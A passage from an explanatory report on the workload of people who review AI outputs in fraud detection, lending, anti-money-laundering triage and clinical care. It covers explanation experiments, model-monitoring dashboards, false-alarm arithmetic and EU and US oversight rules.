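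With the data alone, the analysts were right 62% of the time and took 60 seconds per payment. With the score, accuracy fell to 51% and time to 45 seconds. With explanations, accuracy was between 57% and 60%, and time between 43 and 50 seconds. Explanations seemed to recover some of the accuracy lost with the score, though the improvement was not statistically significant.

The researchers had chosen the sample so that half of the payments were fraudulent, so random guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The analysts were used to far less fraud. In one set of payments that all three reviewed with the score, they classified 77% as legitimate. Their poor accuracy may partly reflect a habit of treating most payments as legitimate, which served them well at work.

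Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same analysts and a realistic fraud rate of 15%. They also let the analysts escalate a payment to a senior colleague, as they could at work. They added two sets of fake explanations, one listing random features and the other listing useless ones, such as the seconds on the payment's timestamp. Analysts reviewed 500 payments under each condition.

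Accuracy is a poor guide at a 15% fraud rate, since someone who approved every payment would be right 85% of the time. The researchers measured lost revenue instead. They estimated that approving a fraudulent payment costs the retailer three times its value, while blocking an honest one costs 0.8 times its value in lost sales. An honest customer is worth four times the payment, counting future purchases. The measure is:

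Revenue lost = (3 × value of frauds approved + 0.8 × value of honest payments blocked) / (4 × value of all honest payments)

With these weights, an analyst should block a payment once the chance of fraud exceeds 0.8/3.8, or about 21%. Blocking at that level scores poorly on accuracy because most of the blocked payments are legitimate.

The published times include ten minutes per escalation to represent the senior colleague's work. The last column below removes this time by subtracting 600 seconds multiplied by the escalation rate.

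| Shown to analysts | Revenue lost | Fraud caught | Escalated | Mean time (seconds) | Time without escalation allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79 | 44 |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51 | 38 |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67 | 48 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 66 | 49 |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 58 | 42 |
| With random features | 9.0% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56 | 49 |
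| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62 | 53 |

The score cut the average time by 28 seconds, but about 22 of those came from fewer escalations and only about six from faster review by the analysts themselves. Adding explanations to the score lengthened review by roughly four to eleven seconds, and none of the explanations significantly changed the revenue lost. The analysts also caught less fraud with explanations than with the score alone, but this difference was not significant either, and each condition included only about 75 frauds.

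The analysts seem to have kept reading the explanations. Without the escalation allowance, they took as long with random features as with SHAP, and longer with irrelevant features, as the final column shows. This casts doubt on Amarasinghe and colleagues' suggestion that analysts had learned to ignore explanations by the end, which they based on SHAP coming first and slowing analysts more than the random features that came late.

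Genuine explanations also made them more confident, but their decisions were no better. They were sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score and between 27% and 36% of the time with genuine explanations. Fake explanations did not raise their confidence in the same way, so they could tell the two kinds apart. Yet their decisions were no worse with the fake explanations, which suggests that the genuine ones had contributed little.

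In interviews, one analyst described ignoring explanations that made no sense and working faster as a result, while another double-checked them. The analysts wanted reasons they could easily verify against other parts of the record, and one asked for the important information in a single window to avoid scrolling. At least some had checked the figures in the explanations more carefully than they might have at work, so the experiment may exaggerate the delay.

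Three analysts at one retailer are a narrow basis for a general rule, and they saw the conditions in a fixed order. The researchers also counted results as significant below p = 0.10, a looser threshold than usual. But several of them worked for Feedzai, a company that sells fraud detection software, and had no obvious reason to want explanations to fail. The second experiment is the better guide because its fraud rate, choices and measure of success are closer to those of the real job.

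### Loan evaluators and the amount of information

Explanations did better in a field experiment on small loans. Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, worked with a large microloan company and varied how much applicant information evaluators saw and whether they saw the reasons for the AI's recommendation. According to W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together* (2025), the smaller set of information had 12 items, such as income, home ownership and repayment history, and the larger set had about 70, including shopping habits, phone use, spending on online gaming and visits to places such as malls and hospitals.

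| Who decided | Information | Default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Company's process before AI | Not specified | 12.8% |
| People alone | About 70 items | 10.6% |
| AI alone | About 70 items | 5.2% |
| People with AI and its reasons | About 70 items | 3.1% |

With the 12 items, an explained recommendation lowered the default rate by 2.5 percentage points compared with people working alone. But people improved on the AI's own decisions only when they had both the larger set of items and the explanation.

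Evaluators did best with the most to read, which looks like the opposite of overload. Lu and Zhang conclude that the combination made evaluators think again, and that they connected a feature the AI had highlighted with others they had overlooked. For example, the AI relied heavily on online gaming, which favoured men. An evaluator who sees gaming among the reasons can look for other evidence that a woman who doesn't play will repay the loan, but has less to find with only 12 items. Evaluators' rethinking reduced the gender gap.

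The fraud analysts also had a full record, so the amount of information can't fully explain the difference. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the fraud model was picking up the same signals as the analysts. Most of the larger loan file was information that loan officers don't normally see, which gave them more to learn from the model's reasons. A default rate is hard to interpret without the approval rate, because a lender can reduce defaults by refusing more people. The gain in repayment also doesn't measure how much longer evaluators took to review 70 items than 12.

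In a related experiment on when evaluators should disagree with an algorithm, *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) compared the same four combinations of limited or rich information, with or without the algorithm's reasons. People and the algorithm together made better decisions than either alone. In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu explains that the algorithm was usually right and that the benefit came from a small number of corrections. Seeing the reasons helped evaluators choose better when to disagree, without making them disagree much more often. Too much disagreement made decisions worse.

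The useful cue was what the researchers call self-contradiction. For example, the algorithm might recommend rejecting an applicant but list steady income and five years of on-time repayments among its reasons. An evaluator can spot that conflict in the explanation before searching the file. Lu also reports that the evaluators wrongly rejected fewer good applicants without approving many more bad ones, which partly addresses the concern about default rates. Lu and Zhang took part in both studies, and the designs overlap, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

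### Loan officers who can overrule the model

Other studies comparing human lending decisions with a model's differ on how much people add. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) ran a randomized experiment on car loans in which algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% more profit and 6.8% fewer defaults than human underwriting. The two performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans. Costello, Down and Mehta studied 428 lenders who used a machine-generated credit score and randomly gave some of them more freedom to depart from it. On average, that freedom reduced credit risk further.

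Limited attention may explain some of the difference. *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* found that loan officers could use only a few of the financial facts that were useful to a model. They concentrated on striking ones, such as a sudden jump in cash flow, and used them as red flags to decide where to ask more questions. This is a sensible use of limited attention when officers can get the answers only through conversation.

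The most detailed evidence on workload comes from *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a working paper on a small-business lender in China. The lender's AI model uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. A loan officer then talks to the applicant online for about half an hour, makes the decision and must write down the reasons.

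The researchers compared the profit on 18,490 loans approved by 24 officers with the profit that the AI's terms would have earned. The officers' terms earned an average of 13,153 yuan, and the AI's would have earned 12,109. But the officers made the result worse in about 43% of cases. They did better when their notes contained information that the model lacked, such as a family's willingness to help with repayments.

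Officers contributed less when they were probably tired. Their average contribution was 0.209% of the amount lent. In the two busiest hours, 10 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 5 p.m., it was 0.233 percentage points lower than at other times, a drop larger than the average contribution itself. On working days around national holidays, it was about 0.38 points lower. Both effects were significant only after July 2024, when the company began to count defaults as well as approvals in officers' evaluations. Chen and colleagues suggest that decisions became more tiring once quality mattered.

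These results are consistent with overload but don't establish it. The company assigned applications to officers at random, but officers may have chosen to review certain kinds of loan at certain hours, and nobody measured their fatigue. The AI's profit is also hypothetical, because the calculation assumes that borrowers would have defaulted equally often on the AI's terms. Officers also lent larger amounts for longer, which can raise profit by itself.

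Officers who asked for documents that the AI had already processed, such as accounts or a business permit, added less value. Chen and colleagues take such requests as a sign of distrust in algorithms. But careful reviewers also look at original documents to check an output, and an officer is more likely to ask for them when something seems wrong. A bank that discouraged these requests because of this result might get faster decisions but fewer real checks.

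The company also put up a large screen showing each officer's progress in real time. When officers were behind their colleagues on approvals, their contribution fell by about 0.7 points, three times the drop in the busiest hours. The screen seems to have encouraged them to approve loans they would otherwise have questioned.

### When a language model investigates the alert

A language model can do some of the searching for the investigator. She receives a written summary of the account history, the earlier alerts and the payee, with a recommendation, instead of a score and a few weighted features. Her work shifts from finding records to checking the summary.

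*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) proposes a way to make that text easier to check. The system retrieves records from the bank's files and then must link its explanation to them, so an investigator can see where each claim came from. If the summary states that the building firm has paid the foreign company before, she should be able to open the record of that payment.

The proposal also includes counterfactual checks, which change a relevant fact slightly and run the case again. For the building firm, a check might replace the new payee with a supplier the firm has paid every month for three years. If the system still recommends escalation with the same reasoning, the new payee probably wasn't a real reason. These checks need not give reviewers more to read if the bank uses them to hold back unstable recommendations, but printing the results of five checks under every alert would.

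How much time this saves depends on how thoroughly the investigator checks the summary. Suppose she spends 20 minutes on an alert, 12 of them searching, and a 300-word summary replaces the search. Reading it takes 75 seconds, so she saves ten minutes and 45 seconds if she checks nothing. If she spends 30 seconds checking each of ten cited facts, that takes another five minutes and cuts the saving by nearly half, to five minutes and 45 seconds.

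Even a full check of the citations covers only what the summary includes. If the system failed to retrieve a second account under the owner's name, every cited fact could be correct and the conclusion still wrong. To find the account, the investigator would have to run her own search, which is the work the summary was supposed to replace. Doctors who check a drafted note also have difficulty spotting missing facts, but they can draw on their memory of the patient.

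*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* sets out tests on synthetic data that measure the quality of the triage, how faithful the explanations are to the evidence, and whether recommendations withstand small changes. Simulated data has an advantage because whoever builds the simulation decides which accounts are laundering money. But the simulated launderers behave only as the programmer imagined, and good results would not show whether an investigator notices a wrong summary or how long that takes.

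Vendors' figures for time saved cannot be verified without a published method. EY's *Are alert backlogs hiding financial crime?* advertises 35% faster case investigations and describes a tool that searches a bank's records for an innocent explanation for an alert, then escalates the alert if it finds none. The article does not specify what the faster investigations were compared with or report how many suspicious cases the tool wrongly dismissed. EY also reports reducing one type of alert at a Swiss bank to about 3% of transactions, but does not give the starting level.

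EY sells these services, but its account of how queues grow is plausible. Banks add rules after new guidance and tighten thresholds after audits, and each change makes sense by itself. Managers then judge the team by how quickly it closes alerts. A language model that shortens each review could let the bank keep more rules. Investigators would then read more summaries a day and be no less tired.

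### How little is known about investigators' fatigue

Diaz, Alsadoon and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Modulation and Human Oversight in AI-Driven AML Systems*, reviewed the literature on trust and decision fatigue in anti-money-laundering work. They propose that an investigator's trust changes with the system's errors, its explanations, the workload and pressure from regulators, and that the system should change in response to investigators' feedback. They describe their method as conceptual synthesis "rather than empirical measurement". They suggest what to measure but do not estimate how many alerts an investigator can handle before the quality of her work declines.

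The case studies in the review by Diaz and colleagues don't separate the effect of fatigue from that of bad management or missing software. They partly link the Australian bank Westpac's record fine to fatigue from excessive alerts, but elsewhere they attribute the breaches to poor oversight and late reporting. They present Santander, which began outsourcing AI monitoring in 2020, as a warning about the practice, but one of the two penalties they list dates from 2019. They also repeat a claim that a vendor's software cut manual work after alerts by 60% at a New York bank.

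The evidence from finance is thinner than the clinical evidence in almost every respect. Gong and colleagues found 21 studies of clinicians' workload, several of which used validated questionnaires. The two fraud experiments used the same three analysts, and neither measured workload. Chen's study is much larger, but it infers fatigue from the time and date. Credit has the best outcome data because lenders eventually see who repays, whereas a money-laundering case that an investigator wrongly closes may never be discovered.

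The fraud experiments are the closest substitute for a test with money-laundering investigators, but the work is quite different. A fraud analyst spent around 40 seconds on a payment, with most of the evidence on one page. An investigator may spend half an hour gathering evidence from several systems. A good summary could therefore save the investigator far more time, but she could also miss more evidence by relying on it.

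## What accountability dashboards ask of reviewers

Managers, committees and auditors are the main readers of accountability dashboards. Frontline reviewers supply much of the data when they enter reasons and sign notes, and their employer may later use it to judge them.

### Model monitoring, reviewer monitoring and compliance records

People use "dashboard" for very different kinds of display. Model monitoring tracks whether the AI system still works, including its accuracy, its results for subgroups of patients or customers, and drift, which is a change in the model's performance or input data after launch. Reviewer monitoring tracks what people do with the output, such as how often they override it and how long they spend on each case. Compliance records hold the evidence that someone followed the procedure, including written reasons, sign-offs and documents describing the model.

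| Display | Main readers | What a frontline reviewer needs from it during a case |
|---|---|---|
| Model monitoring | Data scientists, IT staff, the model's owner, a governance committee | A warning if the model is paused or unreliable for this kind of case |
| Reviewer monitoring | Team managers, quality staff | Nothing |
| Compliance records | Auditors, regulators, lawyers | A place to enter the decision and the reason; the model's intended use if the case is unusual |

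The doctor with the sepsis alert had a panel showing that one in eight recent alerts on her ward was real. That figure comes from model monitoring, and it's worth including because she can read it in a second and use it to judge how sceptical to be. A chart of the model's accuracy over the past year would take longer to read and wouldn't help her decide about this patient.

Reviewers occasionally need a model's documentation urgently. *Beyond Deployment*, an interview published by the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe), gives a hypothetical example from Susannah Rose, who works on AI governance at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. A model built to predict kidney function in very sick intensive care patients is visible in the record system, and a clinician uses it for an outpatient. The result could be falsely reassuring and delay treatment. One line beside the score stating which patients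 the model is for would prevent this better than a long document in another system.

Model monitoring can also reduce reviewers' work even if they never see it. HMP Global Learning Network's *Ensuring Accuracy in Clinical AI* describes a model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to identify high-risk veterans. The model's positive predictive value fell by 4% between 2016 and 2021, adding about 18,000 false positives among more than five million veterans. False-positive referrals to palliative care rose from 61% to 69%. A clinician who sees a few referrals a month would be unlikely to notice that change, but a monthly system-wide count could reveal it.

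### How Vanderbilt designed its monitoring system

Vanderbilt's model-monitoring system is called VAMOS, the Vanderbilt Algorithmovigilance Monitoring and Operations System. Peter Embí, a professor of informatics there, coined "algorithmovigilance" by analogy with pharmacovigilance, the practice of watching for harmful effects of drugs already in use.

*Human-centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system* (Salwei, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team built the system. They held nine design sessions in which clinicians, hospital leaders and technical experts helped create early prototypes. After building a working version, they interviewed eight more people, quickly sorted the comments into themes and revised the design. They then carried out a heuristic evaluation, in which specialists check a screen against established usability principles.

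Embí (2025), in *Creating an AI-Enabled, Academic Learning Health System*, lists nine requirements that emerged from the design work:

- Support users with different goals and levels of expertise.
- Support many kinds of algorithm and ways of using them.
- Show basic facts about each model, how critical it is and whom to contact.
- Measure performance and detect drift.
- Let users choose the period they want to examine.
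- Collect and display feedback from the people who use the model.
- Keep notes and action items for each algorithm.
- Produce reports for different audiences.
- Help technical, operational and clinical teams communicate.

Only two or three of these concern statistics. Most are about getting information to someone who can act on it.

The first layer of the display is a dashboard of all the models. Users can expand "accordion" summaries for more detail, and each model has its own page. In Embí's mock-up of the dashboard, each model has one row, which gives its name, whether it is active, how critical it is, and its status on performance, process, outcomes and fairness. A column of notices gives the reason for concern. A model called Cornelius, which predicts readmission to hospital, has the notice "Fire rate increase", meaning it is triggering more alerts than before. A model for bleeding after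 childbirth has an "Urban/rural issue". If any status turns red, the system alerts that model's listed contacts.

With 20 models, the four status columns would give a manager 80 cells to scan, though most weeks she could ignore the green ones. The notice column also shows her what kind of problem to look for, such as "Accuracy drift," which a red square alone doesn't.

The first users Embí lists for VAMOS are the hospital's AI governance committee and its health IT department, so it did not begin as a tool for doctors to use between patients. Clinicians still give feedback and serve on the teams that respond. Salwei and colleagues found those teams particularly hard to support because their members are spread across the health system.

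The interviews and the heuristic evaluation both led to improvements. These methods are good at finding missing functions and confusing labels, but they cannot show whether a hospital with VAMOS notices a failing model sooner, or how many hours a week its staff spend reading the display. That would require a trial, or at least a comparison of response times before and after the hospital started using the system.

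By 2026 the hospital was using what Embí called a "1.0 version", according to Healthcare Innovation's *VAMOS Collaborative*. This version sets limits for measures such as accuracy, drift, fairness and responsiveness to alerts. When a measure goes outside its limits, the team can investigate, update the model, notify others or pause the algorithm. Responsiveness depends on the staff as well as the model. If clinicians stop responding to an alert, the cause could be a rise in false alarms, a badly timed message or a shortage of nurses, and the dashboard doesn't show which. In the DiMe interview, Rose similarly says that an anomaly could come from a flaw in the model or from a person misusing it.

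Embí's team has also made the platform open source and formed a group of health systems to develop it. Hospitals running the same model could warn one another about problems, which is part of the appeal. For example, a problem affecting Hispanic patients might show up first at a hospital that treats more of them.

### How UCSF chose what to measure

*IMPACC Monitoring*, from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), describes a method for limiting the number of measures, which UCSF first used for AI scribes. Staff searched published studies for measures and matched them to the health system's monitoring framework. A panel of AI officers, informatics specialists, data scientists, clinicians and researchers then rated each measure from 1 to 9 for importance and for feasibility. The panel used a modified Delphi process, a structured way of reaching agreement among experts, and could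 add ideas of its own.

*Building Trust in AI Scribes* (Yazdany, Soleimani and colleagues, 2025) presents 14 measure concepts, drawn from areas such as fairness, robustness, effects on workflow, value and clinicians' experience. A measure went forward if it scored at least 7 for importance and at least 5 for feasibility. Smaller groups worked out which notes or patients to sample, where the data would come from and how to analyse it. The full group then met again to settle the list.

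The two cut-offs do different jobs, as these invented ratings show.

| Possible measure | Importance | Feasibility | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' rating of the burden of writing notes | 8 | 7 | Keep |
| Share of visits in which clinicians use the scribe | 7 | 9 | Keep |
| Characters typed per note | 5 | 9 | Drop |
| Errors in the draft that the clinician failed to correct | 9 | 3 | Drop |

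The importance cut-off removes figures that software can produce easily but nobody needs. The feasibility cut-off is riskier because it could remove the count of missed errors. Counting them means comparing signed notes with recordings, which is slow, and a panel could reasonably rate it as impractical for every clinic. The dashboard would then show relief and usage but not whether the notes were right. A hospital could keep the measure by checking a small random sample, perhaps 50 notes a month.

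In slides for a National Academies workshop in April 2026, Jinoos Yazdany, who directs AI monitoring at UCSF, lists automation bias and loss of skill among the effects to monitor. She also describes building language models to find critical safety events in the comments that physicians send through the scribe software. If that works, safety staff won't have to read every comment to find those events.

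Some of UCSF's figures could help protect reviewers. Yazdany reports that the average progress note grew from 5,683 to 5,961 characters, or about 5%. The extra 46 words or so take 12 seconds to read at four words a second. That is trivial for one note, but every later clinician who opens the record has to read them too.

### Four hundred checks a week

Monitoring every model thoroughly produces many results. A hospital that checked 20 models every week, using five metrics for each of four subgroups of patients, would run 400 checks a week. If each check had a 1% chance of a false alarm when nothing had changed, the hospital would get an average of four false alarms a week, or 208 a year.

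The chance that one check raises no false alarm is 0.99. If the checks are independent, the chance that all 400 raise none is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 1.8%, so there is a 98% chance of at least one false alarm in any week. If an analyst needs two hours to investigate each false alarm, four false alarms take up a full working day.

Real faults are rarer than false alarms. Suppose that in a typical week one of the 400 checks has a real fault behind it, and the system detects such faults 66% of the time. The analyst gets, on average, 0.66 true alarms and about four false ones, so only about one alarm in seven is real. People who monitor the models can then develop alert fatigue, just like the doctors who receive the models' alerts.

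Layered displays don't solve this. If the 400 results are grouped into 80 coloured cells of five checks each, and a cell turns red whenever any of its checks raises an alarm, each cell will be falsely red about 5% of the time, so the manager will still see about four red cells a week with no real cause.

The hospital could make the test stricter. Each check would need a false alarm rate of one in 8,000 to bring the chance of any false alarm in a week down to about 5%. The hospital could also keep the 1% test but act only when the same check raises an alarm two weeks in a row. The table compares the rules for a lasting change of three standard errors in a metric, or three times the typical size of its random error, assuming that the errors follow a bell curve and are independent from week to week.

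| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarms a year | Average wait before a real change raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One result beyond the 1% limit | 208 | 1.5 weeks |
| Two in a row beyond the 1% limit | About 2 | 3.8 weeks |
| One result beyond the 1-in-8,000 limit | About 3 | 5 weeks |

Waiting for a second result removes 99% of the false alarms and detects a change of this size sooner than the stricter limit would. It would be a bad rule for a sudden breakdown, such as a laboratory feed that starts sending blank results, because the model could mislead doctors for an extra week. A hospital could flag very large changes immediately and wait for a second result before flagging moderate ones.

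In practice, checks are correlated because several metrics come from the same predictions, and one broken data feed can turn all 20 of a model's results red at once. The average stays at four false alarms a week, but they arrive in clusters, with more quiet weeks between them. Grouping alerts by model and probable cause would give the analyst one problem to investigate instead of 20. Small subgroups also make metrics unstable. If a ward had only eight sepsis cases in a subgroup last month, one missed case lowers the model's sensitivity by 12.5 percentage points.

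### Who responds to a red cell

Rose considers acting on problems harder than detecting them. She says a dashboard can work perfectly while "nobody's doing anything with it". John Lee, an emergency physician and consultant, says in *AI in Clinical Practice*, another presentation at the April 2026 workshop, that monitoring after launch often amounts to "dashboards no one has staff to act on". Both are giving their professional opinion and neither counts how often this happens, but the false alarms in the example show how easily it could.

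Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, recommend naming the people responsible before a tool goes live. Each tool should have a business owner who understands the clinical work it affects and a technology owner who understands the tool, even if a vendor supplies it. A separate governance team should oversee them, with no overlapping members if possible. Someone should have the authority to pause the tool, and staff should have a plan for working without it. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* likewise recommends writing a plan in advance that sets out alert thresholds, how often people will review the results, who is responsible and when to withdraw the model.

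Naming someone as a model's owner doesn't give them time to monitor it. The business owner may be a senior doctor with a clinic to run, and a hospital with 20 models could name the same informatics specialist for half of them. Joyce and colleagues suggest matching the monitoring to the risk. A low-risk tool might need only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button and an occasional review. If half of the 20 models in the example moved to this lighter monitoring, the weekly checks would fall from 400 to 200 and the false alarms from four to two.

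Duke Health, whose AI governance programme helped write the paper, tries to keep the work away from frontline staff. A person who reports a safety event uses the hospital's normal form, which now has a flag for AI. If the flag is set, a clinician and a monitoring specialist from the governance team join the investigation, and the clinician documents the severity and cause. The dashboards, which the reporter never has to open, show leaders the number of issues and safety events by severity, tool and location.

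This arrangement still depends on someone recognising that AI was involved. A patient doesn't usually know that a model ranked her as low risk, and Joyce and colleagues warn that clinicians may not know either. A dashboard can therefore show few reported events either because the tool is safe or because nobody has linked it to the harm.

### Legal duties in Europe

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their abilities and limits, interpret and override their output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, which the Act calls automation bias.

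Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support. The organisation must also monitor how the system operates and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Banks can meet some of these duties through the governance and record-keeping that financial law already requires.

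Neither article sets a maximum number of cases or a minimum time per case. A hospital could train its doctors, give them authority to override the sepsis model, and still send them 107 alerts in a shift when they have time to check only 72. "Necessary support" could reasonably include enough time to check, but a court or regulator would have to decide that. Awareness of automation bias may be a weak safeguard by itself, since warning people about errors had mixed effects in the personnel selection experiment.

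These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. According to the National Law Review, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for AI in products already covered by safety law, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028. The ward's sepsis model would probably belong to this second group. The Act's credit category excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, so the alert about the building firm may not bring the bank under these rules.

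The amendment simplified documentation duties for small and medium-sized companies, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). But Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* reports that providers of high-risk systems must still monitor them after sale and have a plan for doing so. The European Commission no longer has to impose a template for the plan and will instead publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027. A hospital that buys from several companies could therefore receive monitoring information in several formats, which its own staff would have to reconcile.

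### Rules for American hospitals and banks

American health IT rules have concentrated on what users can find out about a model. Under a federal rule finalised in December 2023, companies that supply predictive tools with certified record systems must make 31 "source attributes" available in plain language, such as the tool's purpose, the data used to develop it and the results of tests for accuracy and fairness. The rule does not require doctors to read this information before acting on an alert.

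A doctor who spent ten seconds on each of the 31 attributes would need more than five minutes, which is longer than the doctor has for the alert. The attributes are more useful to the committee that buys the model and to whoever writes the one-line warning about its intended patients. In late 2025, the government proposed removing the source-attribute requirements to reduce the burden on software companies. If that happens, a hospital would have to get the same facts through its contract. Joyce and colleagues already advise hospitals to ask vendors for known limitations and for notice of any update that could affect safety.

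In April 2026, the US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced guidance from 2011 that had shaped how banks document and test their models. The older guidance called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who are independent enough to question a model and influential enough to get it changed. That is a task for model validators, who examine the model as a whole, and a fraud analyst with 40 seconds per payment could not do it.

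The new guidance asks banks to adjust their controls to their size and complexity and the risk of their models. The regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the three agencies involved: "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". A bank that keeps elaborate records for every minor model can no longer claim that this guidance requires them. Other laws, including those on money laundering, still require records.

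The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, though it covers conventional AI models, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. At an American bank, it would cover the model that scored the £9,400 payment at 0.87 but not a language model that summarised the same case, even though the summary could easily influence the investigator more than the score. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) reports that the agencies plan to ask for information about generative and agentic AI, which is an early step towards any guidance on it.

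### Does being accountable make people check?

People seem to pay more attention to what they personally have to answer for. The Australian junior doctors, for example, gave low priority to alerts sent to a whole team. A handful of interviews can't establish how large this effect is.

What people are accountable for matters as much as whether they are accountable. The progress screen in Chen's study made loan officers accountable for the number of loans they approved, apparently at the expense of quality. Jodyn Platt, a third speaker at the April workshop, quotes a version of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

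Time per case would be an especially poor target. A manager who rewards speed encourages reviewers to skip checks, and one who sets a minimum of three minutes may find that people leave the window open while they do something else. Errors caught would be a better measure, but each reviewer sees too few errors to be judged this way. Suppose a clinician signs 100 drafts a month and three contain a serious error. A clinician who catches half finds 1.5 a month on average, and one who catches 80% finds 2.4. With so small a difference, it would take a long time to tell a good checker from a mediocre one.

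The form's design also affects whether reviewers agree with the software. Hospitals often ask for a reason when a doctor dismisses an alert but not when the doctor accepts it. In the example of 107 alerts, typing a proper reason for dismissing each of the 99 false ones would take nearly 50 minutes, at 30 seconds each. A busy doctor will choose the first reason on the list instead, and the hospital will learn nothing about the model from the 99 answers. Agreeing is also easier with draft notes, because a doctor can sign one with a click but has to work to correct it.

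Bank investigators have a different incentive. An investigator who closes an alert may have to defend that decision years later if the customer turns out to be a criminal, but is much less likely to hear again about an innocent customer they reported. Reporting doubtful cases is therefore safer for the investigator, even if the extra reports are of little use to the police. This may be one reason why, by Swift's estimate, so few reports are of immediate use.

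### Records for learning and records for blame

Yazdany gives an example from her own practice. A patient was having serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. They decided to stop it, but the AI scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus".

If she corrects the line and reports it, the hospital can look for the same mistake in other notes and press the vendor to fix it. Joyce and colleagues argue that near misses like this are especially valuable because they happen more often than harm and expose the same weaknesses. Lee points out that a mistake in one note can enter the patient's problem list and later summaries, where the next AI system treats it as confirmed history. A record of where the statement came from lets the hospital trace and remove the copies.

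If the doctor misses the dangerous instruction, it stays in the record with her signature under it. The record doesn't show that the vendor's software invented the instruction, that the hospital scheduled her next patient immediately afterwards, or that, in Lee's description of normal practice, she had about five seconds to sign. An investigation that looks only at the signature will find the doctor at fault.

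The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Writers on medical law use "liability sink" for a clinician who is held legally liable for an AI system's error. Reviewers are most at risk when they have formal authority but no realistic chance of catching the mistake.

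Reviewers should still be responsible for some errors. A doctor who had the transcript, enough time and a clear warning, but signed without looking, has failed at a task she could have done. Most records, however, don't show whether a doctor had those things. The software usually has data on how many alerts were waiting, how long the shift had lasted, which version of the model was running and whether the monitoring team had already found a fault in it. If the hospital stored those facts with the signature, an investigator could ask whether a competent person would have caught the error under the same conditions.

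Using the same record for learning and discipline creates a conflict. Joyce and colleagues want staff to report concerns freely, and suggest that policymakers consider legal protection for organisations that share information about AI safety events. They also recommend tracking how people use AI tools, retraining some users and removing access for serious misuse. Both recommendations are sensible, but a nurse who thinks she might lose access because of a report has a reason not to file it. Fewer reports would then make the safety dashboard look better. Keeping near-miss reports away from managers who assess performance would reduce that risk, but it would also make a repeatedly careless reviewer harder to spot.

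### Adding case review and dashboard work together

The workload studies mostly cover one task at a time, such as deciding on a payment or editing a note. The published accounts of VAMOS and UCSF's measures cover how to design a display and what to put on it. None of this work gives a figure for the combined load of reviewing cases, recording reasons and reading dashboards.

To measure the total workload, researchers could log the time staff spend on every screen and ask them to complete the NASA Task Load Index at the end of the shift, instead of after a single task. They could also plant known errors and compare how many staff catch in weeks with and without the extra recording. They would need to include the dashboard's owners and analysts, because a task moved from a doctor to a data scientist still has to be done.

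When the queue is already too long, even small additions to a reviewer's work leave more alerts unread. The reviewer with 107 alerts and six hours had time for 72 of them at five minutes each. If she also spends ten minutes reading a performance report and 30 seconds recording a reason for each alert, she finishes 63 and leaves 44 unread instead of 35. A dashboard that times her only from opening an alert to making a decision would show no change in her speed.

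## Review time, time pressure and fatigue over a shift

Reviewers can miss errors because they have been watching for too long, errors are rare, they are tired or the queue leaves them too little time. Long hours don't always make reviewers less accurate. In a very large study of breast screening, experts worked faster and raised fewer false alarms as a session went on, with no clear fall in the number of cancers they found. Review times can show only that a check was too short to be real, so a hospital, insurer or bank has to count the errors that reviewers catch and miss to find out whether review works.

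### Four causes of missed errors

People get worse at detecting rare signals as a monitoring task goes on, an effect called the vigilance decrement. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to the Second World War, when radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on watch. In the classic experiment, Norman Mackworth had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour.

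The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. It can affect even a rested reviewer on her first case. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues explain it with a model in which people search each image for less time and want stronger evidence before they report a target.

Mental fatigue is a loss of concentration after long effort, and it can persist from one task to the next. Time pressure means having too little time for each case, which can happen at any hour.

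| Cause | What it predicts when the AI is mostly right |
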